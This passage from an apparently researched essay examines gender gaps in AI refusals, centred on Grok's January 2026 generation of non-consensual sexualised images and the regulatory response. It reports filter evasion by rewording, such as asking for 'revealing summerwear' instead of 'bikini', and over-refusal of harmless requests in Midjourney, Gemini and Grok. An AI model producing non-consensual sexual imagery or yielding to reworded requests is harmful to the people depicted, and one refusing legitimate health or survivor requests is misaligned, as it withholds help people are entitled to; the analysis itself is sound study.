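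| Oh | 5 to 6 January | 24 hours of images | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| CIR | One hour on 7 January | 1,625 abusive requests | 72% concerned women |

The totals differ partly because the definitions differ. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, and it didn't look at the prompts. Its 3 million images therefore include some of invented people, and perhaps some that users requested of themselves. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample, so from sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

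Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour also appears as 6,700 a day in Indicator, a publication about digital deception. The hourly version is far more plausible, since 1.8 million images in nine days is more than 8,000 an hour.

Despite these uncertainties, the main finding stands that Grok sexualised women on an enormous scale. Most of the victims weren't famous, since only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures. Most of the people requesting the images seem to have been men. Software classed 83% of the faces in their profile pictures as male, though only about 30% of the profiles showed a face.

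The counts are much weaker evidence of whether Grok treated the genders differently. Women appeared in 74% of Bouchaud's images of people. If each image showed one person, the published percentages imply that about 60% of the women and 40% of the men were in minimal attire. But differences in what users requested could explain that entire gap. In CIR's hour of data, 98% of the requests about women were sexual, compared with 66% of those about men. Requests about men more often aimed to humiliate, for example by making a man fat or dressing him as a terrorist. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, so these shares may not hold for all requests. To measure a gender gap in refusals, researchers would also have needed the requests Grok turned down.

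### Three weeks of pressure

Governments reacted quickly, most of them with laws they already had:

| Date in January 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 | India's IT ministry gives X 72 hours to report on what it is doing about obscene images. French prosecutors promise to investigate. |
| 3 | Malaysia's communications regulator announces an investigation. |
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacts X and xAI urgently. |
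| 8 | The European Commission orders X to preserve its documents about Grok. |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok. |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation. |
| 16 | California orders X and xAI to stop generating explicit images without consent. |
| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation of X. |

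X first limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, on 8 or 9 January. Fortune (2026) reported that the deepfake expert Henry Ajder called this a "blunt instrument" that would probably not satisfy regulators. Free users could still edit pictures elsewhere on X.

The more important changes came on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes a statement by X's safety team that contained two restrictions. Worldwide, the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X would also block all users from generating images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" through Grok on X, but only if they were "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

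### Blocking only where the law requires it

The second restriction is unusually direct evidence that law affects refusals. X treated countries differently in the same week, with the same model, and gave legality as the reason. Comparing OpenAI with Google, or 2022 with 2026, always leaves other explanations, because the companies have different cultures and the news changes from year to year. Fear of scandal can't easily explain why X treated countries differently, because a picture generated in a country without a ban could embarrass X just as much.

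The block applied in Britain, among other places. Users there who asked for such an image were told that Grok couldn't generate it, according to TechSpot (2026), and X said it was complying with the law against creating intimate deepfakes. Ministers had announced that week that they would bring the offence into force, as the online safety charity SWGfL notes in *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*, but it didn't take effect until February. X's decision to change its product before the law applied makes it more plausible that other companies have tightened their filters in advance. However, X acted only weeks early, while OpenAI's 2022 filters came years before these laws.

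PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reports Musk as saying that Grok refuses only illegal requests and adapts to local laws.

The block also went further than the British offence, which depends on a lack of consent. X's announcement covered all real people in bikinis, with no exception for someone editing a photo of herself. A woman in London who wanted to see how a swimsuit would look on her would have been refused for legal reasons, even though the law allowed her request. X can't easily check consent, so refusing everyone was the safer choice.

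Three things limit what we can conclude from the case. X never published a list of the countries where the block applied, and nobody seems to have sent identical prompts from several countries to see whether refusals varied with local law. Political pressure also varied by country along with the law. The British prime minister had said he was open to banning X, so X may have been responding to that threat as much as to a statute. The worldwide restriction had no connection to local law, which suggests that the scandal also changed what Grok refused.

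The restrictions initially covered Grok on X but not Grok's own app or website. The Online Safety Act could explain this, because it focuses on content that users share. Embarrassment could explain it equally well, because pictures made on X were public, unlike those made in the app.

### What still got through

AI Forensics' follow-up report, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share of the Grok account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. X announced its main restrictions only on the 14th, so they can't explain most of the fall. Either X had changed its filters earlier without saying so, or the limit to paying subscribers had driven away many of the people requesting such images, so the fall doesn't prove that Grok was refusing more requests.

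Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement, the Grok account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Reporters at The Verge, a technology news site, also got past the block by changing their wording. Quartz describes how "bikini" could trigger a refusal while "revealing summerwear" or a crop top sometimes did not. A filter like this can refuse a harmless request that contains a blocked word and accept an abusive one that avoids it.

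Reuters ran the most systematic test of Grok after the curbs. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that six male and three female journalists uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating edits. They often added that the person had not consented or was a victim of abuse. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a difference that could easily be chance (p-value about 0.10). Otherwise, it often returned an error or drew a different person. It returned a message that the request was inappropriate in only seven cases.

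The journalists put the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Those refusals were right, and they show that a company could block this abuse with the technology it had in January 2026. The test did not measure how many harmless requests the three products also refused. Reuters would have needed to test harmless prompts too, such as a woman's request to change the colour of her own swimsuit.

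More than half of the requests CIR collected repeated the same or similar phrases, and CIR argues that X could have blocked those phrases "without unduly impacting" other uses. The idea is sensible, but CIR's keyword search would tend to find repetitive requests, and CIR didn't test the phrases on harmless requests. X's own experience with "bikini" suggests that a short list of blocked words would miss some abuse and block some ordinary edits.

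### Whether Grok treated women and men alike

Grok has treated men and women differently, but the direction of the difference has changed over time. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode. It exposed women more than men, rather than refusing requests about women more often. Ticong (2025), in *From Taylor to Scarlett*, reports that the news site Gizmodo often got topless or fully nude women from it without asking for nudity, including a nude or revealing picture of Martha Washington, George Washington's wife. Men such as Barack Obama and Jeff Bezos were shown with little more than their shirts removed, even when the prompts were identical.

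The curbs of January 2026 seemed to protect men less than women. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) describes a test by a male reporter at The Verge who uploaded photos of himself. Grok put him in bikinis and fetish gear and showed genitals he hadn't asked for. It did this for free in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X, and rarely refused, although it sometimes blurred the result. TechSpot reported that in Britain, Grok would still put men and even objects in bikinis.

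If this difference was real, Grok refused more requests about women than about men, which resembles the gap in the claim. But X's announcement referred to "real people", and the British offence protects adults of either sex, so the law would not by itself have produced such a gap. X may have concentrated on the requests that had caused the outrage, which were mostly about women, or its filter may have been trained on examples in which nearly all the victims were women.

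Grok also had no way to verify that the man in the photos was the one asking, so it couldn't assume the requests were harmless. The gap was therefore a failure to protect men, as it was when ChatGPT-4o explained how to kill a man.

It is uncertain whether the gap exists at all. The Verge's reporters also got images of undressed women by rephrasing their requests, and the Reuters journalists got bikini pictures of both a woman and a man. Reuters had photos of both sexes and could have calculated separate rates, but it did not publish any. Such a comparison would have been small, but better than any now available for Grok.

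### Harmless edits in April 2026

The clearest reports of over-blocking in Grok came three months later. On 30 April, PiunikaWeb described a wave of complaints on Reddit from subscribers who could still generate new images but could not edit them. Grok rejected harmless edits as well as explicit ones, even when the characters were fully clothed. One user was only trying to keep a character's appearance consistent between scenes. Another could add clothes to a figure but could not then remove them.

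Many users assumed, with some reason, that xAI had secretly tightened its rules. It had removed a setting for sexual content the month before, and a filter against child abuse material had mistakenly locked some people out of their accounts. But a screenshot of what seemed to be a customer support message attributed the problem to a fault, which some users linked to a new feature xAI was testing. By 1 May, sexual edits were working again in one part of the product, though filters still blocked edits made through the chat. A deliberate response to the law would probably not have ended so quickly.

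These complaints show that harmless requests failed, which is evidence of an unreliable filter. They don't show that it blocked images of women more often than images of men, because there are no counts of blocked requests and the blocked characters don't seem to have been mainly women.

### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

Almost a year after the scandal, neither the UK nor the EU had finished its main investigation. In October 2026 Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom had also found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X. Ofcom says on its case page that this wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok and that X fixed it at once. X can respond to any provisional findings before Ofcom makes a final decision.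 The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is investigating separately, as the law firm CMS notes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

The European Commission's case against X falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed another law when it could have enforced this one. The question is fair, because X's existing duties required it to assess the risk of a public undressing tool before releasing it. But the Act does little about private apps or websites, so enforcing it would have left much of Grok's output unaffected.

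In the United States, pressure has come mainly from the states. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI in January to ask how it would prevent such images. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Virginia accused them of having "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users to Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now develops Grok, replied that it had tightened its protections promptly and that people who create such material should be prosecuted.

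The Virginia suit could increase over-refusal because it compares Grok with its competitors. If courts accept that standard, an AI company could be held liable for having looser filters than its rivals, even in a state with no law on image generators. Companies across the industry could then tighten their filters, as they could under the EU ban's "state of the art" standard. So far this is only an argument in a lawsuit, and the companies dispute the accusation.

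Individuals have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualised images of her, and xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. In July the company brought its first case against a user, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that xAI was also defending itself against suits that seek to hold the company responsible. If courts hold users mostly responsible, companies will have less reason to refuse doubtful requests.

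Grok's platform was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June 2026, months after xAI's promises, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Hosting is a separate problem from generation, because a stricter image filter doesn't remove pictures that are already online.

### Nudification sites after the EU ban

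The EU's ban had little immediate effect on sites made for digitally undressing people. On the afternoon the ban took effect, 2 December 2026, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation checked the ten most popular of these nudification sites on behalf of Green members of the European Parliament. Nine were online, and the other, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. NewsIreland.EU reports that the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The researchers warned that the sites still had no meaningful safeguards.

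One afternoon is too short to judge a law, and the politicians who commissioned the check wanted stricter enforcement. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. That may work better than pursuing each site separately, because the sites need app stores, search results and adverts to find customers. But Engadget reported that Apple and Google kept Grok in their stores in January while removing smaller apps that did the same thing. Grok's size seems to have protected it from removal, even though size also made X an easier target for regulators.

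The check suggests an uneven effect. OpenAI and Google have offices, paying customers and reputations to lose in Europe, so they have reason to refuse doubtful requests. An anonymous site can ignore the law until someone finds its owner or cuts off its payments. Mainstream products may therefore refuse too much while specialised ones refuse nothing, and a woman who only wants to edit her holiday photo may be refused because of abuse that happens elsewhere.

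But the evidence that nudification sites work is stronger than the evidence that mainstream image generators over-block. The researchers could open the sites and see that they worked. The best evidence for over-blocking is still the test by Cheng and colleagues, which predates the ban and didn't compare the genders. Grok also breaks the pattern, because it was a mainstream product that blocked far too little.

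Stopping a large product from undressing people prevents a great deal of abuse even if small sites survive, so uneven enforcement isn't a good argument for allowing it. Grok's daily output far exceeded that of older tools because it was free, easy to use and part of a large social network. One of the biggest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 videos in total at its peak in 2023. Precision matters more for large products, though, because a false positive rate of 1% affects many more people on ChatGPT than on a small site.

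### Bing and Midjourney in 2023

The best-known complaints about image generators blocking content about women predate the laws on AI nudification. In February 2023, Melissa Heikkilä reported in MIT Technology Review that the image generator Midjourney rejected prompts containing words such as "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix" and "vulva". It also blocked a few words for male anatomy, including "sperm" and "testicles", but most of the banned words Heikkilä found concerned women's bodies. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, described the ban as a temporary measure against shocking or gory pictures while the company improved its AI.

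This is solid evidence of over-blocking, because anyone could type the words and see the result. A biology teacher who wanted a drawing of a placenta couldn't get one, although a placenta is not sexual. The case is also one of the few in which outsiders can see the cause of a gender gap. The list, which people had written, contained more words for women's anatomy than for men's. Holz explained it by referring to disturbing pictures, not legal duties. Midjourney later introduced AI moderation that considers the whole prompt, so the 2023 list is not a guide to what it blocks today.

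The evidence about Microsoft is much thinner. In autumn 2023, after Bing Image Creator had switched to DALL·E 3, users complained on forums that it rejected ordinary prompts just for mentioning a woman. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happened or tried the same prompts with "man". The tool was also blocking many other things at the time. Windows Central, a news site about Microsoft products, reported that it even censored pictures from its own "Surprise Me" button, which supplied a random prompt. Some of the prompts about women may therefore have been rejected because the filter was too strict in general. Microsoft has since added newer models to the tool, and the complaints from 2023 can't show how those models behave.

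Banned words have continued to cause problems. Victoria University of Wellington's *How AI-generated images are reinforcing gender stereotypes* (2025) describes AI image prompts from users who faced a ban on "bikini", "speedo", "bra" and "underwear". The ban included a word for men's swimwear, so it wasn't aimed only at women. It stopped people who asked plainly for a swimsuit but barely slowed down those who wanted nudity. Users asked for spandex or yoga wear, or named a lingerie brand, and often got images of women in revealing clothes or nude.

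### Health questions, sexual violence and erotic fiction

Chatbots that refuse questions about women's health or sexual violence could do more damage than an image generator that won't draw a swimsuit. There is very little evidence on how often chatbots refuse such questions. No published survey seems to measure how often patients or survivors have had a harmless question refused, or to compare women with men.

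Tests of medical chatbots mostly look for wrong answers. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) gave 13 models difficult questions on subjects such as pregnancy and cancer, and the models failed about 60% of the time. The failures included outdated treatments and missed emergencies. The researchers had chosen questions that models tended to get wrong, so the failure rate for everyday questions is surely lower. These errors are serious, but they are different from excessive caution, and changing the rules on sexual content would not fix them.

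People sometimes cite evidence from social media instead, where a gender gap in moderation is well documented. In 2022, the Center for Intimacy Justice, a US advocacy group, surveyed 60 businesses that sold products for women's sexual and reproductive health, and all of them reported that Facebook had rejected some of their adverts. The group found that Facebook had accepted adverts for erectile dysfunction treatments. Businesses with no rejected adverts had less reason to take part in the survey. But Facebook was applying rules for advertisers to public posts, and a chatbot answers private questions under different rules and with different filters, so women can still ask ChatGPT about the menopause even if Facebook rejects their adverts on the subject.

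The most detailed case involving survivors comes from The Register, a technology news site, which reported in May 2025 that an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had broken an app for survivors of sexual assault. Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, had built the app to help survivors describe what had happened and to turn their accounts into structured reports for the police. He had loosened the filter for sexual content in Google's settings, but after the update Gemini refused to process the accounts anyway.

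This was almost certainly over-refusal, since those settings allowed the content and its purpose was to help victims. Such a failure would affect more women than men, because women are more often the victims of sexual assault. There is no sign, however, that Gemini accepted the same accounts from men, so the case fits indirect discrimination better than the gender gap described in the claim. The evidence is also only one developer's report about a preview model. The sudden change after an update suggests a technical fault or a new threshold, and none of the reporting linked it to a new legal duty.

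Writers of erotic fiction have complained about AI filters for longer. In 2021 the company Latitude added a filter to AI Dungeon, a text game built on an OpenAI model, after players had used it to write sexual stories about children. Players soon found that the filter also flagged innocent phrases, including one about an 8-year-old laptop, because it treated the computer's age as a child's. Latitude had a pressing reason to act, and the mistake had nothing to do with women.

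Later complaints from fiction writers are mostly about company policy. When ChatGPT refuses to write an explicit love scene between adults, it is usually following OpenAI's rules, not over-refusing. These rules may disadvantage women more, because women write and read most romance fiction. To find a gender gap in the refusals themselves, someone would have to submit the same scene twice, once from the woman's point of view and once from the man's, or with the characters' roles swapped. This test would be easy to run and would provide better evidence than more forum posts.

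## Whether unequal caution is itself a gender bias

A gender gap in refusals can harm women directly by keeping health information from them. A woman who can't get an answer about a lump in her breast is worse off even if nobody thinks less of women as a result. The gap could also harm women indirectly by strengthening other people's prejudices, but researchers would have to test that on people, not on models. Some gaps may not be unfair, because women face a greater risk of certain kinds of abuse.

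### How refusals could wrong women

A model that draws a man in swimming trunks but refuses to draw a woman in a swimsuit treats only the woman's body as indecent. Social media companies have made similar distinctions. In 2018 the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, including pictures of "female-presenting nipples". Gerrard and Thornham (2020), in *Content moderation*, cite the ban as an example of how platforms police women's bodies. They use the term "sexist assemblages" for how a platform's guidelines, search results and recommendation algorithms combine to reinforce narrow gender roles.

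Gerrard and Thornham's main example is eating disorders. They searched Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr for ten related keywords and collected 975 images. Pinterest blocked a search for "proana", a term for content that promotes anorexia, and offered help, but it also suggested searching for "skinny body goals". They think platforms restrict such content partly out of a paternalistic wish to protect young women, especially white women. The Pinterest case shows how a protective rule can block a word and leave the harmful ideal in place. But the case is weak evidence of unequal moderation, because they didn't compare posts about men's bodies. Platforms also had a good reason to act, since eating disorders can be fatal.

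Refusals can also withhold information. Golunova (2025), in *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, argues that automated moderation misses much abuse of women and often wrongly restricts women's lawful replies to it. A chatbot could make both mistakes. If a woman pasted in a sexual threat and asked how to report it, a filter might block her request because it contained the threat, yet miss a threat in milder words.

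If models refuse to depict women, or if filters reduce their presence in the training data as OpenAI's did for DALL·E 2, women may also appear in fewer AI-generated pictures. Stamboliev (2026), in *How AI Hype Helps Render Women Invisible*, argues that AI can make women invisible while leaving them open to sexual violation. But Stamboliev's main fear is that artificial women will replace photographs of real ones, and a model that refused to draw women might even slow that replacement. The paper offers no data on how often it happens.

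### Benevolent sexism

The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske developed a theory in 1996 that helps explain how protection can harm women. They divided sexism into two kinds that support each other. Hostile sexism portrays women as manipulative rivals who want power over men. According to *A systematic review of the ambivalent sexism literature* (Bareket and Fiske, 2023), benevolent sexism portrays women as pure and moral but weak, and as deserving men's protection as long as they conform. Psychologists measure both kinds with a questionnaire called the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory.

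Barreto and Doyle's *Benevolent and hostile sexism in a shifting global context* describes several bad effects of benevolent sexism, which many people find harmless or flattering. Observers rate a woman as less competent when she receives help that assumes she is dependent, whether or not she asked for the help. Women's cardiovascular systems react less strongly to benevolent than to hostile sexism at first, but take longer to recover. In healthcare, patronising attitudes are linked to discouraging women from having mammograms in order to spare them anxiety, although mammograms seem to reduce their anxiety about cancer. Medical Xpress (2011) adds that women who expected benevolently sexist help in a masculine workplace became distracted and performed poorly.

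Glick's *BS at Work* gives an example closer to a chatbot's refusal. In a survey of managers in the energy industry, women reported receiving less criticism than men did. Sparing someone criticism may seem kind, but it gives them less chance to improve. A chatbot that avoided sensitive subjects whenever they concerned women could likewise seem considerate while withholding something useful.

However, research on benevolent sexism is about how people treat one another, and a filter that blocks a picture because of its score has no attitude to women. A user who sees only an error message may not connect it with gender. Benevolent sexism can also benefit women, for instance when they receive shorter prison sentences than men for the same crime. Most of the studies come from a few countries, and the questionnaire's scale for benevolent sexism works poorly for African American and Latinx participants.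 The theory makes it plausible that protective refusals harm women, but only studies of refusals could confirm this.

### When greater risk justifies more caution

Women are the main targets of sexual deepfakes on public platforms. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined about 50,000 conversations on X from February and March 2026 in which Grok had generated an image. X had already announced its restrictions by then. About 3% of the conversations led to a sexualised picture of a real person made without consent. Of the people targeted, 80.9% looked feminine and nearly a quarter were private individuals. According to EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, many nudification apps don't work on pictures of men.

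In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) asked more than 16,000 adults in ten countries whether anyone had taken, made, shared or threatened to share intimate images of them without consent. Men and women reported this at the same rate, though women reported greater harm. In an earlier survey that they cite, men were more likely than women to report sexual deepfakes of themselves. PsyPost describes a study in which people who had shared sexual deepfakes more often reported sharing ones of men (56%) than of women (41%).

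These findings can all be true because public platforms contain many pictures of celebrities and strangers, whereas surveys also cover abuse between partners, and victims may not know that a fake of them exists. A safeguard that protected only women would therefore miss many male victims.

The disagreement over unequal caution is partly about what equality means. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, so a model should respond the same way to requests that differ only in gender. Substantive equality takes account of people's circumstances and results, and can require treating a disadvantaged group differently. A model that checked edits of women's photos more carefully than men's would violate formal equality but could promote substantive equality, because identical checks might leave women facing much more of the abuse.

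Substantive equality also addresses part of the complaint about visibility, because weak safeguards can make women less visible, just as excessive ones can. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that people who request nudified pictures want control and power over their targets as well as sexual gratification. The abuse can drive women out of public life. *'Virtual rape'* (Davies, 2026) cites a UN Women study in which 41% of women had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse.

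But a higher risk doesn't justify unlimited caution. Suppose users request 1,000 photo edits, half of them of women, and 30 of the requests are abusive, including 24 that target women. Then 4.8% of the requests to edit women's photos would be abusive, compared with 1.2% for men. The risk would be four times as high for women, yet a rule against editing any woman's photo would block 476 acceptable requests to stop 24 abusive ones. This risk also doesn't apply to health questions or to pictures of invented women, which don't use anyone's photo.

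### The feminist dispute over pornography law

MacKinnon and Dworkin's view of pornography could justify caution even about invented women. They argued that pornography itself subordinates women, as well as depicting their subordination and risking more of it later, because it presents them as things for men to use and makes their inequality seem natural and sexy. In 1983 they drafted a law for Minneapolis that would have let women sue people who made or sold pornography, but the mayor vetoed it. Indianapolis passed a version in 1984, which a federal appeals court struck down the next year in *American Booksellers v. Hudnut*. The judges accepted that such material tends to perpetuate women's subordination, but held that the government couldn't penalise speech for the view of women it expressed.

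This argument doesn't support a simple nudity filter. The proposed laws covered sexually explicit material that subordinated women, for example by showing them as objects who enjoy pain or humiliation. MacKinnon criticised traditional obscenity law for focusing on morals instead of harm to women, and a filter that classifies pictures by bare skin has the same fault.

Other feminists opposed the Indianapolis law. In a brief to the appeals court, the Feminist Anti-Censorship Taskforce argued that the law would reinforce the idea that sex degrades women and that women need special protection from it. The group also warned that officials could use vague terms such as "subordination" against feminist and lesbian work.

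That warning partly came true in Canada. In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld the criminal ban on obscenity as a way to prevent harm, particularly to women, rather than to protect morals. Under its test, explicit sex with violence would almost always be obscene. Degrading or dehumanising sex would be obscene if it created a substantial risk of harm, and other explicit material would generally be legal unless its production involved children. About two months later, Toronto police seized a lesbian erotic magazine, *Bad Attitude*, from Glad Day, a lesbian and gay bookshop, and a court convicted the shop the following year.

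Canadian customs officers also repeatedly held up shipments to Little Sister's, a lesbian and gay bookshop in Vancouver. In 2000 the Supreme Court found that they had discriminated against the shop, but it blamed the way officials had applied the customs law and so left most of the law in place. MacKinnon and Dworkin pointed out that such seizures had begun well before *Butler*, so the ruling can't have started them. Still, the Glad Day case shows that a rule meant to protect women can be enforced against women's own work. An AI company runs a similar risk when it asks labellers to decide what is "degrading", although a model's refusal is much milder than a seizure or a conviction.

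### Less protection for men

Another complaint is that models that protect women more carefully protect men too little. In Fulgu and Capraro's dilemmas, for example, GPT-4 objected more strongly to abusing a woman than to abusing a man. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in everyday conflicts. The researchers took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with every combination of genders. Four models then judged whether the poster was at fault.

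The odds that a model would blame the poster were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman instead of a man. In one post, a man had refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

The effect is smaller than the odds make it sound. Changing either person's gender altered only 5% to 19% of verdicts, and some of those changes favoured men, so the net shift in women's favour was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points. The study suggests that models can treat harm to men as less serious even when they answer, though it didn't measure refusals.

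This complaint fits the theory of benevolent sexism. People who think of women as fragile may also think of men as tough enough to look after themselves, and so neglect men while patronising women. SPSP, a society of psychologists, notes in its summary of Bareket and Fiske's review that ambivalent sexism also limits men's opportunities and affects their well-being.

### The parity problem

A company can close a gender gap in refusals by refusing fewer requests about women or more requests about men. Either change makes the refusal rates equal, but one can make the model worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests about women, and the same about men. It refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 30 of the harmless ones about women, and 50 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones about men. The table shows how many mistakes it makes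 before and after each change.

| Requests | Mistakes now | Refusing fewer about women | Refusing more about men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 harmful answers | 100 harmful answers | 20 harmful answers |
| Harmless | 40 wrongful refusals | 20 wrongful refusals | 60 wrongful refusals |

Refusing fewer harmful requests about women would remove the gap but add 40 harmful answers. Gemini's smaller gap came about partly in this way, and Balestri warned that the extra answers could normalise violence. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a general version of this problem the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then making some people worse off to achieve it is in one way better, even if nobody gains. A company can avoid this problem by trying to reduce mistakes and using the gap to find them.

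A filter can be equally accurate for women and men and still refuse more edits of women, so equal refusal rates aren't always the right goal. Suppose it catches 90% of abusive edits and wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable ones, whatever the person's gender. If 5% of edits of women and 1% of edits of men are abusive, it will refuse 6.4% of the edits of women and 2.9% of the edits of men. Researchers who study fairness in algorithms call such equal error rates equalised odds. Women get more protection where they face more abuse, but an acceptable request about a woman is no more likely to be refused than one about a man. Equal error rates aren't enough by themselves, because a filter could be equally bad for both.

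### Judging a gap by the type of request

Whether a gap is unfair, and how a company should close it, depends mainly on whether the requests are harmless, harmful or acceptable only with someone's consent.

Suppose one user asks how to check her breasts for lumps and another asks how to check his testicles. Both requests are harmless. If a model answers only the man, it is biased against women, and its developer should make it answer both. Deepfake abuse, however common, would not justify the difference, because neither user is asking for an image.

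A request for a message to frighten a former wife into dropping a court case is harmful, and so is the same request about a former husband. If a model correctly refuses the first but helps with the second, the company should fix the mistake by making it refuse both.

The hardest case is a request to edit a photo of a clothed adult to show them in swimwear. The edit may be harmless or abusive depending on whether the person agreed to it, which the photo doesn't show. The company should ask for the same evidence of consent from women and men, for example through an opt-in feature like Sora's. It could still look more carefully for signs of abuse in edits of women. If it can't check consent at all, refusing both kinds of edit is probably fairer than refusing only edits of women, because men are victims too. The drawback is that people who want to edit their own photos this way must use another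 service.

This test can't settle disagreements about what is harmful. Someone who accepts MacKinnon's argument might object to a pin-up of an invented woman but not to one of an invented man, because only the first adds to an existing inequality. MacKinnon's feminist opponents might see both as harmless. A company has to choose between these views and should explain its choice in its published policy, so that users and researchers can tell whether a difference in treatment is deliberate or a mistake.

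### Whether refusals change users' attitudes

Nobody seems to have tested whether unequal refusals make users more prejudiced against women. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 599 people saw a series of AI answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than true ones. But the refusals were unrelated to gender, and the researchers measured people's opinions of the AI system, not of women.

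*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer. In its experiment with 480 people, how a chatbot responded strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the user's motive. A refusal might therefore persuade someone that a harmless request was improper. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models tend to justify refusals on moral grounds and that newer ones apologise less, which could add to this effect. But a user could come to think that a request for a swimsuit picture was improper without thinking any less of women.

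There is better evidence that chatbots influence people through what they write. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 students write a career plan for a fictional man or woman. Some used an assistant with hidden instructions to follow gender stereotypes, and 71% of these students suggested a job stereotypical of the person's gender, significantly more than in the other groups. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements. Two weeks later, the changes had grown. Both experiments used chatbots that pushed people in a chosen direction, whereas a short refusal gives a user far less to absorb.

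Biased output also doesn't show how users will react to it. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models for advice on job negotiations, using female and male names. On average, the models recommended that men ask for $5,820 more than women, and they gave parental leave and remote work higher priority for women. Born and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural and long-term studies are needed to find out whether such advice affects careers.

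Researchers could test fairly simply whether unequal refusals increase sexism by randomly assigning people to use one of three chatbots for several weeks. The first would sometimes refuse harmless requests about women, the second would refuse just as many harmless requests but split them equally between those about women and those about men, and the third would refuse none. Participants would complete the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory before the experiment, at the end and a few months later. With about 400 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider small. If sexism rose only among users of the first chatbot, unequal refusals would be the likely cause. The refusal rates would have to be realistic, because studying a chatbot that refused every request about women would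 reveal little about the effects of one that refuses a few in a hundred.
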